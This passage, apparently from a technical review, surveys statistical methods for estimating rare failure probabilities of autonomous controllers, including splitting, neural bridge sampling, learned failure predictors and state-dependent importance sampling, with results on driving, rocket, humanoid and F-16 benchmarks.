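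At one near-crash per 1,250 miles, OpenPilot would have had about 8,000 near-crashes in the 10 million miles already driven. Norden and colleagues mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Attentive drivers and radar probably prevented many, and near misses seldom become public. The simulated roads may also have been more dangerous than real ones.

The weather in the base distribution gives some reason to think so. Norden and colleagues drew the sun's height uniformly between the horizon and directly overhead, so it is never night. They drew cloudiness from 0 to 30 in half of the scenarios and from 60 to 100 in the other half, with rain whenever it reached 70, so it rains in 42% of scenarios. If two thirds of the failures happened in rain, and it rains during only 5% of real driving, the same simulated failures would imply one failure in 2,000 miles instead of one in 1,250. Reporting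 separate failure rates for rain and dry weather would let readers adjust the estimate for their own climate.

The conversion to miles has a similar weakness. Every 200 metres, the simulation starts again with new positions and speeds, drawn independently for each car, so a fast car can begin close behind a slow one. If most near-crashes come from such starts, doubling the length of each run to 20 seconds would double the distance but add hardly any near-crashes, so the rate per mile would fall by almost half.

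Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call it a false rejection when a car fails a test that it could not have passed within its normal capabilities, such as its maximum braking. Norden and colleagues avoid assigning blame, so their figure may include some false rejections. Including them is reasonable when estimating how often crashes happen, but not when judging OpenPilot's driving.

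No sampler can correct any of this, because splitting, importance sampling and plain Monte Carlo all estimate the same p, which is defined by one base distribution and one simulator. A better sampler only estimates p more precisely. Norden and colleagues make the same point, and regard building and validating P0 as an open research question. Simulator credibility still concerns practitioners. When five of them at a car company rated 12 questions about testing for *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), it came third, at 4.2 out of 5.

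Li and colleagues also found that most of the eight autopilots they tested could pass a difficult test and fail an easier one. Splitting doesn't assume that harder tests cause more failures, because it ranks scenarios by what happened rather than by how difficult they look. But it does assume that a dangerous scenario usually stays dangerous after a small change. If the autopilot is erratic, the chains may reject most of the changes they try and leave the copied scenarios as they were.

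### Traffic rules, and copies that branch off mid-run

Many traffic rules are harder to turn into a numerical measure than collisions are. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) expresses them in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Each statement has a *robustness*, which is positive if the rollout obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. For "always keep at least the safe distance", the robustness can be the smallest value of the actual distance minus the safe distance during the rollout. For "eventually", it is the largest value during the rollout, and for "A and B", it is the smaller of the robustness of A and that of B. Corso and colleagues caution that robustness can change abruptly and that quantities with large numerical values can dominate it.

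Innes and Ramamoorthy tested a complete driving system, from perception to control, on a four-second lane change. The only randomness came from perception errors, which they modelled on the mistakes of a real lidar detector. Because new errors occur at every time step, they could generate new rollouts from the surviving ones without MCMC. They copied a surviving rollout up to the moment when its robustness first fell below the current threshold, then simulated the rest with new random errors. For an "always" rule, robustness is the smallest margin so far, which cannot grow as the run continues, so the copy is certain to stay below the threshold. This method requires a simulator that can restart from the middle of a run.

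The experiment started with 250 rollouts, replaced 25 per round, and was repeated five times. The reference was 100,000 plain rollouts. The table shows the estimated probability, in units of 10^-3, of breaking each of four rules based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Plain Monte Carlo, 250 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 | 8.8 ± 6.2 | 12 ± 4.0 |
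| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 | 1.5 ± 2.1 | 0 |
| Preserve the traffic flow | 3.6 | 4.7 ± 3.4 | 0 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.048 | 0.35 ± 1.8 | 0 |

Splitting's estimates were reasonably close for the first three rules and about seven times too high for the rarest. Cross-entropy importance sampling did far worse, estimating 7 × 10^-6 for the first rule and practically zero for the rest. On the traffic-flow rule, it produced more and more failures while its estimate fell, which suggests that it had concentrated on a few very unlikely failures.

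Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that splitting gives better estimates in fewer simulations, but the comparison with plain Monte Carlo is uneven. For the braking rule, replacing a tenth of the rollouts each round takes about 59 rounds, or nearly 1,500 partial reruns on top of the initial 250 runs. If the reruns were on average half as long as full runs, the total would equal about 1,000 full runs. Plain Monte Carlo with 1,000 runs would have a standard error of 1.4 × 10^-3, which is smaller than splitting's 2.1 × 10^-3 if that figure is the standard deviation between repetitions. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the varying number of simulations complicates comparing efficiency.

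The ideal formula predicts a standard error of only 0.3 × 10^-3 for this rule. The difference is likely due partly to the fact that all copies of a survivor share its past, so they are far from independent. Ties can also stop the algorithm. Innes and Ramamoorthy sometimes found that all the rollouts at a stage had the same robustness, which left no basis for choosing which ones to discard. For the rarest rule, this happened unacceptably often when they replaced either too few or too many rollouts per round.

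## Neural bridge sampling: rockets, racing cars and a verified controller

A splitting chain uses only whether each rollout lies beyond the current threshold. This doesn't show which small changes would make a scenario more dangerous, so the chain tries changes at random. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, a 2020 paper by Sinha, O'Kelly, Tedrake and Duchi, replaces the hard thresholds with a smooth penalty whose slope shows which changes bring a scenario closer to failure.

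### A penalty that grows in steps

Let f(x) be a safety measure, with higher values safer, and let a rollout fail when f(x) is at or below γ. Write gap(x) for the distance left to failure: f(x) − γ for a safe rollout and 0 for a failing one. Sinha and colleagues sample scenarios in proportion to

P0(x) · exp(−β · gap(x)).

With β = 0, this is the base distribution. As β grows, safe scenarios become less likely, until in the limit only failures remain. The penalty is zero for every failure, however severe, so failures keep the relative probabilities they have under P0.

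This is *exponential tilting*. In the earlier normal example, a draw x fails if it exceeds 4, so the gap for x below 4 is 4 − x. Below 4, the tilted density has the shape of the original bell curve shifted right by β. At β = 4, about 16% of the samples fail, and at β = 8, half do.

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, give a short proof that an exponential distorts the base distribution P0 less than any other reweighting with the same average danger score. If a tester reweights P0 by a factor r(x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P0 is the average of r ln r under P0. Minimising it while holding the average of the danger score S(x) at a chosen value gives ln r(x) = β S(x) + constant, which is an exponential tilt. Here the score is minus the gap.

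The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from P0 and run them.
2. Raise β until the extra penalty factor averages 0.3 over the current samples.
3. Copy scenarios in proportion to that factor, so that the ones nearest to failure multiply.
4. Move each copy with eight steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.
5. Estimate how much the total weight shrank in this round, and repeat from step 2 until enough of the samples fail.

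If Z_k is the average of exp(−β_k · gap(x)) under P0, then

p = (Z_1/Z_0) · (Z_2/Z_1) · … · (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) · (share of the final samples that fail).

As in splitting, a tiny number becomes a product of manageable ones.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats a scenario as a ball on a landscape where probable scenarios lie low. Each step gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a moment, and accepts or rejects its new position. Along the way, the slope of P0 pulls the ball towards ordinary scenarios, and β times the slope of f pulls it towards failure.

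### Why not just follow the gradient?

Sinha and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show what goes wrong if a tester uses gradients to push every random scenario downhill on f until it fails, then reweights the results. Each scenario is a pair of independent standard normal numbers, x1 and x2, and it fails when x2 and the absolute value of x1 are both at least 3. The failures fill two corners of the plane, with a total probability of 2 × 0.00135², or about 3.6 × 10^-6.

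The safety measure is f(x) = −min(|x1|, x2), so its slope depends only on the smaller of |x1| and x2. A scenario at (1, 2) moves sideways to (2, 2) and then up the diagonal to (3, 3). Scenarios from all over the plane end up on the same two diagonal lines, whereas true failures are scattered over the corners.

Weights cannot correct this. The correction factor must account for how much the move squeezed space, which depends on the second derivatives of f. Here those derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the formula gives no squeezing, even though the move collapsed a whole area onto two lines. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids the problem because it moves position and momentum together in a way that preserves volume exactly. It uses the gradient only to propose moves, and the acceptance rule keeps the distribution correct.

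The penalty has a kink where failure begins, and the conference's meta-reviewer asked Sinha and colleagues to show that the sampler is still valid there. They argue in the appendix that a chain has zero probability of landing exactly on the kink, and that the acceptance rule corrects any remaining error.

### Bridges and overlap

The obvious way to estimate Z_k/Z_{k−1} is to average the ratio of new to old density over the old samples. That is plain importance sampling, with the old distribution as the proposal. *Bridge sampling* uses both sets of samples:

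Z_k/Z_{k−1} ≈ [average over old samples of sqrt(new/old)] / [average over new samples of sqrt(old/new)].

This compares each distribution with a third one between them, which here is simply the same tilt with β halfway.

The accuracy depends on the overlap G, the integral of sqrt(old · new) after scaling both densities to integrate to one. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. With N independent samples from each, the relative squared error of one ratio is about

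(2/N) · (1/G² − 1).

For two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are t apart, G is exp(−t²/8). With 1,000 samples from each, the relative error is 2.4% at t = 1, 6% at t = 2 and 33% at t = 4. In 100 dimensions, a shift of only 0.4 in each coordinate gives t = 4.

More rounds with smaller steps would improve the overlap, but every round needs more rollouts. Sinha and colleagues instead train a normalising flow after each round to map the samples to a standard normal distribution. An invertible map leaves Z unchanged as long as the densities include the stretching factor, which the flow tracks. After mapping, both distributions look like nearly the same bell curve. For the two shifted curves, the flow only has to subtract each centre to make the ratio exact. Training the flow needs no new rollouts, but evaluating the mapped points takes two rollouts per sample in each round, in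 addition to the eight for moving the sample. The chains also run in the mapped space, where a thin, bent region of failures becomes rounder and easier to explore.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the relative squared error is at most 2KD/N for K rounds, where D is an upper bound on 1/G². K grows with log(1/p), so the total number of simulations needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of log(1/p). Ideal splitting scales the same way, so any advantage of neural bridge sampling has to come from better overlap and chains that move better. The proof assumes very many samples and chains that mix perfectly, and one conference reviewer called the guarantees weak.

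### The results

The table gives the average of (estimate/p − 1)² over ten trials, so 0.01 means a typical error of 10% and 1 means 100%. All methods used roughly the same number of simulator calls, which Sinha and colleagues put at 50,000 to 100,000, although their detailed settings give 71,000 to 111,000. The "expected" column is 1/(Np), the theoretical value for plain Monte Carlo.

| Problem | p | Simulator calls | Plain Monte Carlo, expected | Plain Monte Carlo, measured | Splitting | Bridge without flow | Neural bridge |
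|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 3.6 × 10^-6 | 111,000 | 2.5 | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.0051 |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10^-5 | 101,000 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.095 |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10^-5 | 91,000 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 71,000 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.0078 |
| Attention racer | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 91,000 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
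| World-model racer | 9.5 × 10^-6 | 101,000 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Neural bridge sampling has the smallest error in every row. But with only ten trials, the errors of two equally accurate methods can differ by a factor of more than three by chance, so its lead over splitting is convincing only for MountainCar and the two racers.

### A proof that covers a line

In MountainCar, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses some whenever it uses the engine. Ivanov and colleagues had built a small neural-network controller and formally verified that it scores at least 90 when the car starts at rest from any position in a certain range.

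Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity with a variance of 10^-4. Over 50 million plain rollouts, the controller then scored 90 or less in 1.6 of every 100,000. The proof is still correct, but it covers only scenarios with zero starting velocity, which have a probability of zero under the new base distribution.

Splitting had a larger error here than plain Monte Carlo, 0.54 against 0.24, but some of that difference is luck. Plain Monte Carlo would find only 1.6 failures per trial on average, and ten trials would give an error as low as 0.24 only about one time in 25. Its expected error is 0.62, roughly the same as splitting's.

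A tie is still a very poor result for splitting, because under ideal conditions its error with these settings should be about 0.013, some forty times smaller than the measured one. Splitting came close to its ideal error on the two-dimensional example. It does much worse on MountainCar because the failure region there is thin and sharply curved. A small random change usually lands outside the region, so the chain rejects it and the copies stay close to their originals. Smaller changes would be accepted more often but would barely move the copies.

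The bridge without a flow has the same trouble, even though it uses gradients. Its penalty factor averages 0.3 and never exceeds 1, so G² cannot fall below 0.3. With well-mixed chains, the error should therefore stay under about 0.07, but it was 0.39. Adding the flow reduced it to 0.095, which suggests that reshaping the space matters more than using gradients on this problem.

### Two rockets

MountainCar has only two dimensions, so a tester could also have mapped its failures on a grid. The rocket problem has 100, because five random numbers describe the wind in each of the 20 seconds of a vertical landing. A rocket fails if it touches down more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad. Stronger boosters make the landing safer but leave less capacity for payload. Rocket 1's boosters have 15% of the main engine's thrust, and Rocket 2's have 10%. Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether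 either rocket fails less than once in 100,000 landings.

Neither rocket meets the target. Rocket 2 misses by so much that plain Monte Carlo can show it. For Rocket 1, 91,000 plain Monte Carlo runs would produce about two failures on average. A rocket that exactly met the target would produce about one, so the count can't reliably show whether Rocket 1 meets it. Neural bridge sampling estimates Rocket 1's failure probability to within about 10%, which is accurate enough to show that it is clearly above the target. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than four million runs for the same accuracy. Splitting, with an error of 18%, would also have been accurate enough to show that Rocket 1 misses the target.

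Sinha and colleagues also reduced the failing wind sequences to two dimensions and found that gusts at high and medium altitude dominated. Rocket 2 fails about ten times as often as Rocket 1, but its failures are more alike, which may make them easier to fix.

### Two racers with the same average

The last two controllers each drive a car in a simple video game, using only the screen's pixels as input. The attention racer selects the most relevant patches of each image and steers by those. The world-model racer compresses the image and combines it with the memory of a network trained to predict what comes next. Over two million random tracks, the attention racer had an average reward of 903 with a standard deviation of 49, and the world-model racer had an average of 899 with a standard deviation of 46. Judged by average reward alone, the two are about equal, with the attention racer slightly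 ahead.

Yet the attention racer scores 150 or less on about 2.5 tracks in 100,000, compared with 0.95 for the world-model racer. The attention racer has two distinct failure modes and the world-model racer has one. The failures occur mainly on tracks where neighbouring checkpoints differ greatly in angle or in distance from the centre.

According to Sinha and colleagues, plain Monte Carlo cannot separate the two racers at rewards below 160, while neural bridge sampling clearly can. But a single run for each racer is not quite enough, because the errors in the table put the two estimates only about 1.25 standard errors apart at the threshold of 150. Averaging ten runs raises this to about four, but takes close to a million simulator calls per racer, at up to a minute each. The reference values are also rough, since two million plain Monte Carlo simulations contain only about 50 failures of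 one racer and 19 of the other. The table's figures for the racers therefore include only the spread between trials, not any bias.

A game and a toy hill are much simpler than commercial software. Warner and colleagues observed in 2026 that researchers had demonstrated rare-failure methods almost exclusively on simple academic driving programs. Warner's team used other methods in its own truck tests.

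### What the tester must supply

Neural bridge sampling needs the slope of f and a base distribution whose density and slope are known. Some simulators can calculate the slope of f by automatic differentiation, which tracks how every intermediate result depends on the inputs. The racing game cannot, because it draws images in the middle of the loop. Sinha and colleagues instead fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates f between completed rollouts, and used its slope. An inaccurate slope wastes moves but does not bias the chain, because the acceptance rule still uses the real simulator. Inaccurate slopes may explain why the errors are so much larger for the racers than for the rockets.

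Sinha and colleagues count a rollout and its gradient as one simulator call, which makes neural bridge sampling look more efficient than it is. Dawson and colleagues, who developed RADIUM, timed rollouts of camera-guided robots with and without gradients. Computing gradients increased the time from 0.70 to 1.72 seconds for a highway rollout, from 2.2 to 6.7 for an intersection, and from 0.39 to 1.77 for a drone flight. If gradients triple the time, splitting can run three times as many rollouts in the same time. Splitting's error on Rocket 2 would then fall to about 0.005, below the neural bridge's 0.0078.

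Khandait and colleagues get their gradients from a generative model that has learned which rollouts tend to occur with which scenarios. They run only selected candidates in the simulator, so every failure they report occurs there, even if the model predicted the rollout wrongly. They search for failures without estimating p, and warn that a stronger tilt also magnifies the model's errors.

### From finding failures to repairing them

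Gradients also help testers who want examples of failures rather than a probability. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on differentiable simulators of a balancing pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian and a lunar lander. They smoothed the failure boundary with a bell curve, much as RoCUS does, so the gradient towards failure grows with the distance from it. In all three cases, they found failures more efficiently and in more parts of the scenario space than two methods without gradients. To reach separate groups of failures, they started 10 chains for the pendulum and 20 for the pedestrian.

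Once a tester has a varied set of failures, the next step is to change the controller. In one demonstration of Dawson and Fan's repair method, a robot arm had to push a bottle aside without knowing its weight, friction or the height of its centre of mass. The original policy knocked the bottle over, but the repaired policy, trained in a simulator that treated the bottle as a plain cylinder, pushed it aside without tipping it over.

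RADIUM, the extension to robots with cameras, weights scenarios by a slightly smoothed version of the penalty in neural bridge sampling and gradually raises the penalty's strength, τ, from 0 to 1. Because τ stops at 1, a safe scenario whose cost is two units short of failure still has a weight of about e^-2, or 14%, so the samples continue to include near misses. RADIUM then samples new policies that stay close to the original and whose cost exceeds the failure threshold by only a small amount, on average, in the scenarios found so far.

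On tasks with cameras, ordinary gradient descent did no better than a search without gradients. Dawson and colleagues suspect that the gradients were poor because the image changes abruptly when one object passes in front of another. The gradient-based chain did better than gradient descent, since its acceptance rule can reject a huge step caused by a bad gradient. But the version of RADIUM without gradients also reached low failure rates on these tasks.

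Dawson and colleagues tested one repair on a one-tenth-scale race car that has to overtake two others using a depth camera. In 1,000 simulated runs, the failure rate fell from 4.4% to 0.6%. In 20 runs with the physical car, failures fell from five to one (25% to 5%). If the repair had done nothing, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the simulated result is stronger evidence that the repair worked.

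The hardware runs are more useful for judging the simulator. If the original policy really failed 4.4% of the time, only about one in 700 sets of 20 runs would include five or more failures. The simulator predicted a kind of crash that occurred on the real track, but it greatly underestimated how often the car would fail.

RADIUM does not estimate p either, so Dawson and colleagues measured the failure rates with plain Monte Carlo. That was enough for a failure rate of 0.6%, but a repair that lowered the rate much further would again need a rare-event estimator. Sinha and colleagues named automated repair as the next use for their estimator.

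## Learned failure predictors: from starting conditions to every time step

Splitting and neural bridge sampling start from ordinary rollouts of the finished controller and work towards its failures. A learned controller will also have crashed or fallen over often during training, and its developers usually still have the records. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used those early failures to train a neural network that predicts where the finished controller will fail.

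They tested two kinds of controller. One drives a car around randomly generated tracks in the racing simulator TORCS and fails if the car hits a wall. The other keeps a simulated humanoid standing from a random starting pose and fails if the head drops below 0.7 m. They trained five controllers of each kind. The median humanoid controller falls once in 110,000 rollouts and was trained on fewer than 300,000. Running the finished controller for another 300,000 rollouts would produce about three failures, far too few to train a predictor.

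Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the failure predictor on rollouts from the controller's own training, leaving out the earliest ones, when the controller failed nearly everywhere. The predictor takes the starting condition x and a description of the controller's version, θ, and outputs the probability of failure. θ records how far training had progressed and how much random exploration the controller was doing.

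The predictor is much faster than the simulator, so a tester can use it to screen scenarios. To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from P0, simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the controller failed.

### Why the best proposal uses a square root

Estimating p takes more care, because the same starting pose may lead to a fall in one rollout and not in the next. Let f(x) be the chance that a rollout from x fails. If f(x) is always 0 or 1, the ideal proposal is the base distribution restricted to failures, as before. Otherwise it is proportional to

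P0(x) · sqrt(f(x)).

To see why, recall that any valid proposal q gives the right average, so the best one is the one with the smallest average squared contribution per rollout. A failing rollout contributes P0(x)/q(x) and a safe one 0, so this average is

Σ q(x) · [P0(x)/q(x)]² · f(x) = Σ P0(x)² f(x) / q(x).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ ab)² is at most (Σ a²)(Σ b²), with equality only if a is proportional to b. Put a = P0(x) · sqrt(f(x)/q(x)) and b = sqrt(q(x)). Since q sums to one,

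Σ P0(x)² f(x) / q(x) ≥ [Σ P0(x) · sqrt(f(x))]².

The right-hand side doesn't depend on q, so no proposal can do better. Equality requires q(x) to be proportional to P0(x) · sqrt(f(x)).

Weighting each condition by f(x) instead of its square root can be no better than plain Monte Carlo. Suppose 1% of scenarios have icy ground, where a robot falls in 10% of rollouts, and on dry ground it falls once in 100,000. Weighting by f puts 99% of the rollouts on ice. A fall on dry ground then has an importance weight of about 100, compared with 0.01 for a fall on ice, and the variance is exactly the same as for plain Monte Carlo, as it is whenever every scenario has some chance of failing. With the square root, half the rollouts are on ice and the variance is 26 times smaller.

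Even a perfect predictor leaves some variance, because chance events during the rollout also affect whether the robot fails. If every starting condition were equally risky, choosing among them would not reduce the variance.

Drawing from this proposal needs no simulation. The tester draws x from P0, keeps it with probability sqrt(f(x)), and simulates only the conditions that are kept. Because the predictor is imperfect, Uesato and colleagues also allow exponents other than one half. A smaller exponent spreads the rollouts more evenly, which helps if the predictor underestimates some risks.

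### The savings in driving and standing

The search results are medians over the five controllers, with the range in brackets.

| Rollouts needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random scenarios | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| To find a failure, predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| To estimate p within a factor of 3, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
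| To estimate p within a factor of 3, predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding one humanoid failure by random search would take 77 hours on average, while the predictor took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training. For driving, the times were 2.7 hours for random search and about 1 minute for the predictor, plus 5 minutes of training.

The gain is much smaller for estimation than for search (34-fold instead of 3,100-fold for the humanoid), because an estimate has to account for every pose, while a search can keep returning to the riskiest ones. The required accuracy is also loose, since the estimate only has to fall between p/3 and 3p in 95% of attempts. Plain Monte Carlo achieves this with about five expected failures.

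These figures exclude the rollouts in the training records. That is fair for a developer who already has those records, but an outside tester may receive only the finished controller. Adding the 200,000 rollouts used to train the humanoid predictor would raise the total to 215,000, still less than half of what plain Monte Carlo needs. The driving predictor used 150,000 training rollouts, far more than the 11,000 that plain Monte Carlo needs.

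Uesato and colleagues did not compare their predictor with the cross-entropy method or splitting, arguing that both need a continuous measure, whereas their own failure signal is binary. This argument is not entirely convincing, because the humanoid fails when its head drops below a fixed height, and the lowest head height would have been a natural continuous measure.

They also used the predictor to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid controller. Plain Monte Carlo found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. With the predictor, they picked a version that falls less than a third as often as the one chosen by plain Monte Carlo.

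### Do weak and strong controllers fail in the same places?

The method depends on early versions failing in much the same situations as the final one. In the simplest case, the failure chance is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g describes how difficult the starting condition is and h how weak the controller is. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often, its records contain 1,000 times as many examples from which to learn g. The predictor may get h badly wrong without doing any harm, because h multiplies every condition's risk equally and cancels when the proposal is scaled to sum to one.

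One of the comparison methods indirectly tests this assumption by rerunning the starting conditions that caused failures during training, most recent first. For the median humanoid controller, this took about 10,000 rollouts to produce a fall, compared with 110,000 for random poses. Old failures are therefore a useful guide, but the final controller copes with nearly all of them, and one humanoid controller didn't fall in any of them. The predictor does much better because it can pick out new poses that resemble those that led to earlier failures.

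The 50 versions of the humanoid controller are harder to interpret. Their reliability rose and fell during training, and the last version was not the best. This is compatible with the product formula if only h went up and down. Some versions may instead have picked up new ways of falling, which would be more worrying, and the failure rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

The most direct evidence is that the estimates approached reference values from 5 million plain rollouts for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. An estimate that misses half of all failures can still be within a factor of 3 of the reference value, but Uesato and colleagues found a similar advantage with narrower ranges, so it seems unlikely that the estimates missed a very large share of failures in these two cases.

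The method would still undersample a new kind of failure. Suppose the final controller fails 1% of the time in some poses that earlier versions handled well, and the predictor puts the risk there at one in a million. With the square root, those poses would appear in the sample 100 times less often than they should. As a partial safeguard, the humanoid predictor assigns higher risks to poses unlike any in its training data. The tester can also run plain Monte Carlo alongside and use the Monte Carlo estimate if that run finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of simulation.

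### Choosing a disturbance at every time step

This kind of predictor can't help much when failures come from chance events during the run. An aircraft may start in a safe position and fail only because several gusts push it in the same direction. If the simulator lets the tester set each gust, the tester can choose these *disturbances* one by one, based on what has happened so far.

Let V(s) be the chance that a rollout now in state s will eventually fail under ordinary disturbances, and V(s, x) the same chance once disturbance x has occurred. The ideal proposal draws complete rollouts as they would occur among failures, so at each step it must draw x with the probability that x has given that the rollout later fails. By Bayes' rule, this is

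ideal q(x | s) = P0(x | s) · V(s, x) / V(s).

The tester multiplies each disturbance's ordinary probability by the chance of later failure, then divides by V(s) so that the new probabilities sum to one. The formula has no square root because the tester now controls all the randomness.

Suppose a robot faces a possible gust in each of three seconds, each with probability 0.1, and falls if it meets at least two. Its failure probability is 0.028. After one gust in the first second, the chance of falling rises to 0.19, so the ideal proposal makes the first gust happen with probability 0.1 · 0.19/0.028, or 0.68. If it does, the second has probability 0.1 · 1/0.19, or 0.53. If the second also happens, the robot has already fallen and the third goes back to 0.1. A rollout with gusts in the first two seconds only has the weight

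(0.1/0.68) · (0.1/0.53) · (0.9/0.9) = 0.028,

which is exactly p. The other failing rollouts have the same weight, because along any run the V in one step's numerator cancels the V in the next step's denominator. Only the first V, which is p, and the last, which is 1, remain.

A tester who knew V exactly would therefore already know p. In practice, the tester has to learn an approximation to V or to the proposal, and the errors accumulate.

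### Why long runs make the weights unstable

As with the walking robot, a rollout's weight has one factor for every step, so small errors in the proposal multiply. Suppose the learned proposal is a normal distribution with the right width at every step, but its mean is 0.22 standard deviations from the ideal. The squared ratio of ideal to learned probability then averages about 1.05 per step. Over T steps, these averages multiply to 1.05^T, so the relative variance of a single rollout is 1.05^T − 1.

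With 20 steps this is 1.65, so 165 rollouts are enough for a relative error of 10%. With 200 steps it is about 17,000, and the same accuracy takes 1.7 million rollouts. If p is 6.6 × 10^-5, plain Monte Carlo would do slightly better than the learned proposal over 200 steps, even though the proposal looks almost right at every step.

### Reinforcement-learning estimators

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces two ways to learn a proposal that depends on the state. The *policy-gradient* estimator extends the cross-entropy method. In each round, it uses the weighted rollouts beyond the temporary threshold to train a neural network to make their disturbances more likely. The *value-based* estimator learns the chance of later failure, V(s, x), and computes the proposal with the formula above. It updates its prediction at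 each time step from its prediction at the next, so it can learn from parts of a rollout.

Corso and colleagues tested the methods on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a simple controller has to balance for 20 steps while random torques disturb it. The rod can fall to the left or to the right. One version has five possible torques and a p of 2.53 × 10^-5, and the other has continuously varying torques and a p of 1.96 × 10^-5. Each method had 50,000 rollouts, in which plain Monte Carlo would find about one failure on average. For comparison, they included a cross-entropy proposal that ignores the state. The table gives the average absolute error over ten trials, as a fraction of p.

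| Method | Five torques: 1 / 2 / 4 proposals | Continuous torques: 1 / 2 / 4 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 0.51 / 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.25 / 0.34 |
| Policy gradient | 0.22 / 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.10 / 0.14 |
| Value-based | 0.43 / 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.56 / 0.30 / 0.34 |

With continuous torques, a single policy-gradient proposal gave a failure probability that was almost exactly 51% too low in every trial. It had learned to push the pendulum over on one side only, so it missed about half the probability of failure. Corso and colleagues therefore trained several proposals together and assigned each rollout to the proposal most likely to have produced it. When they used two, one specialised in falls to the left and the other in falls to the right, and the error dropped to 10%. This experiment cannot show greater accuracy, because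 the 5 million reference rollouts contained only about 98 failures, which gives the reference value a relative error of 10%.

The value-based proposals each tended to cover both sides instead of specialising, probably because they all learned from the same store of past rollouts. Both estimators failed in early experiments with many disturbances per step, which is a serious limitation for a robot with many sensors.

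### State-dependent proposals trained with MCMC

A policy-gradient estimator trains on weighted rollouts, so unstable weights disturb its learning as well as its final estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, use MCMC to avoid weights in training. They maintain a set of rollouts and repeat three steps:

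1. Run a new batch with the current proposal and store each rollout with its weight.
2. Pair each new rollout with one in the maintained set, and let it replace the old one with probability min(1, v_new/v_old). Here v is the rollout's weight times a smooth version of fail(x), which avoids a sudden drop to zero for safe rollouts.
3. Train the network to make the disturbances in the maintained set more likely, counting each rollout equally.

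At the end, all the stored rollouts go into an ordinary importance-sampling estimate, so the rollouts used for learning are not wasted.

Delecki and colleagues tried this on the pendulum with continuous torques and on three larger problems. In the crosswalk problem, the disturbances control a pedestrian's movement and a car's errors in perceiving it. In aircraft collision avoidance, they control how fast an intruding aircraft climbs or descends. In the last problem, they are sensor errors in an F-16 whose automatic system has to pull it out of a dive. Each method again had 50,000 rollouts and ten trials, and errors in the results are absolute errors divided by p.

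| | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Collision avoidance | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps × disturbances per step | 20 × 1 | 100 × 5 | 40 × 1 | 200 × 6 |
| p (× 10^-5) | 1.96 | 5.90 | 2.23 | 6.59 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 1.13 |
| Policy gradient | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| State-dependent with MCMC | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

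The F-16 result is the most impressive because each rollout involves 1,200 random numbers. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.2 million rollouts for an average error of 0.09, 24 times as many as the learned method. The saving is similar for the crosswalk and somewhat smaller for collision avoidance. Policy-gradient estimates for the two aircraft problems were on average 91% too low.

The pendulum comparison is less clear. The policy-gradient error of 0.47 is close to the 0.51 that Corso and colleagues reported for a single proposal, and they had already reduced the error to 0.10 by using two proposals. Ten trials are also few enough for chance to affect the results considerably. For example, plain Monte Carlo should in theory have an average error of about 0.45 on both the crosswalk and the F-16, but the measured values were 0.28 and 0.74.

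Training without weights does not entirely remove the instability. If one rollout's v is 1,000 times larger than that of each new rollout, each attempt to replace it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, so the network keeps training on it. A few such rollouts do less damage when the set is large.

The learned proposals also show how failures happen. For the F-16, the proposal increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft should pull up. The automatic system levels the wings before pulling up, so the error delays the pull-up until it is too late. In the crosswalk problem, the pedestrian steps into the road and slows down, which keeps them in front of the car for longer.

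### Adaptive stress testing and its failure policies

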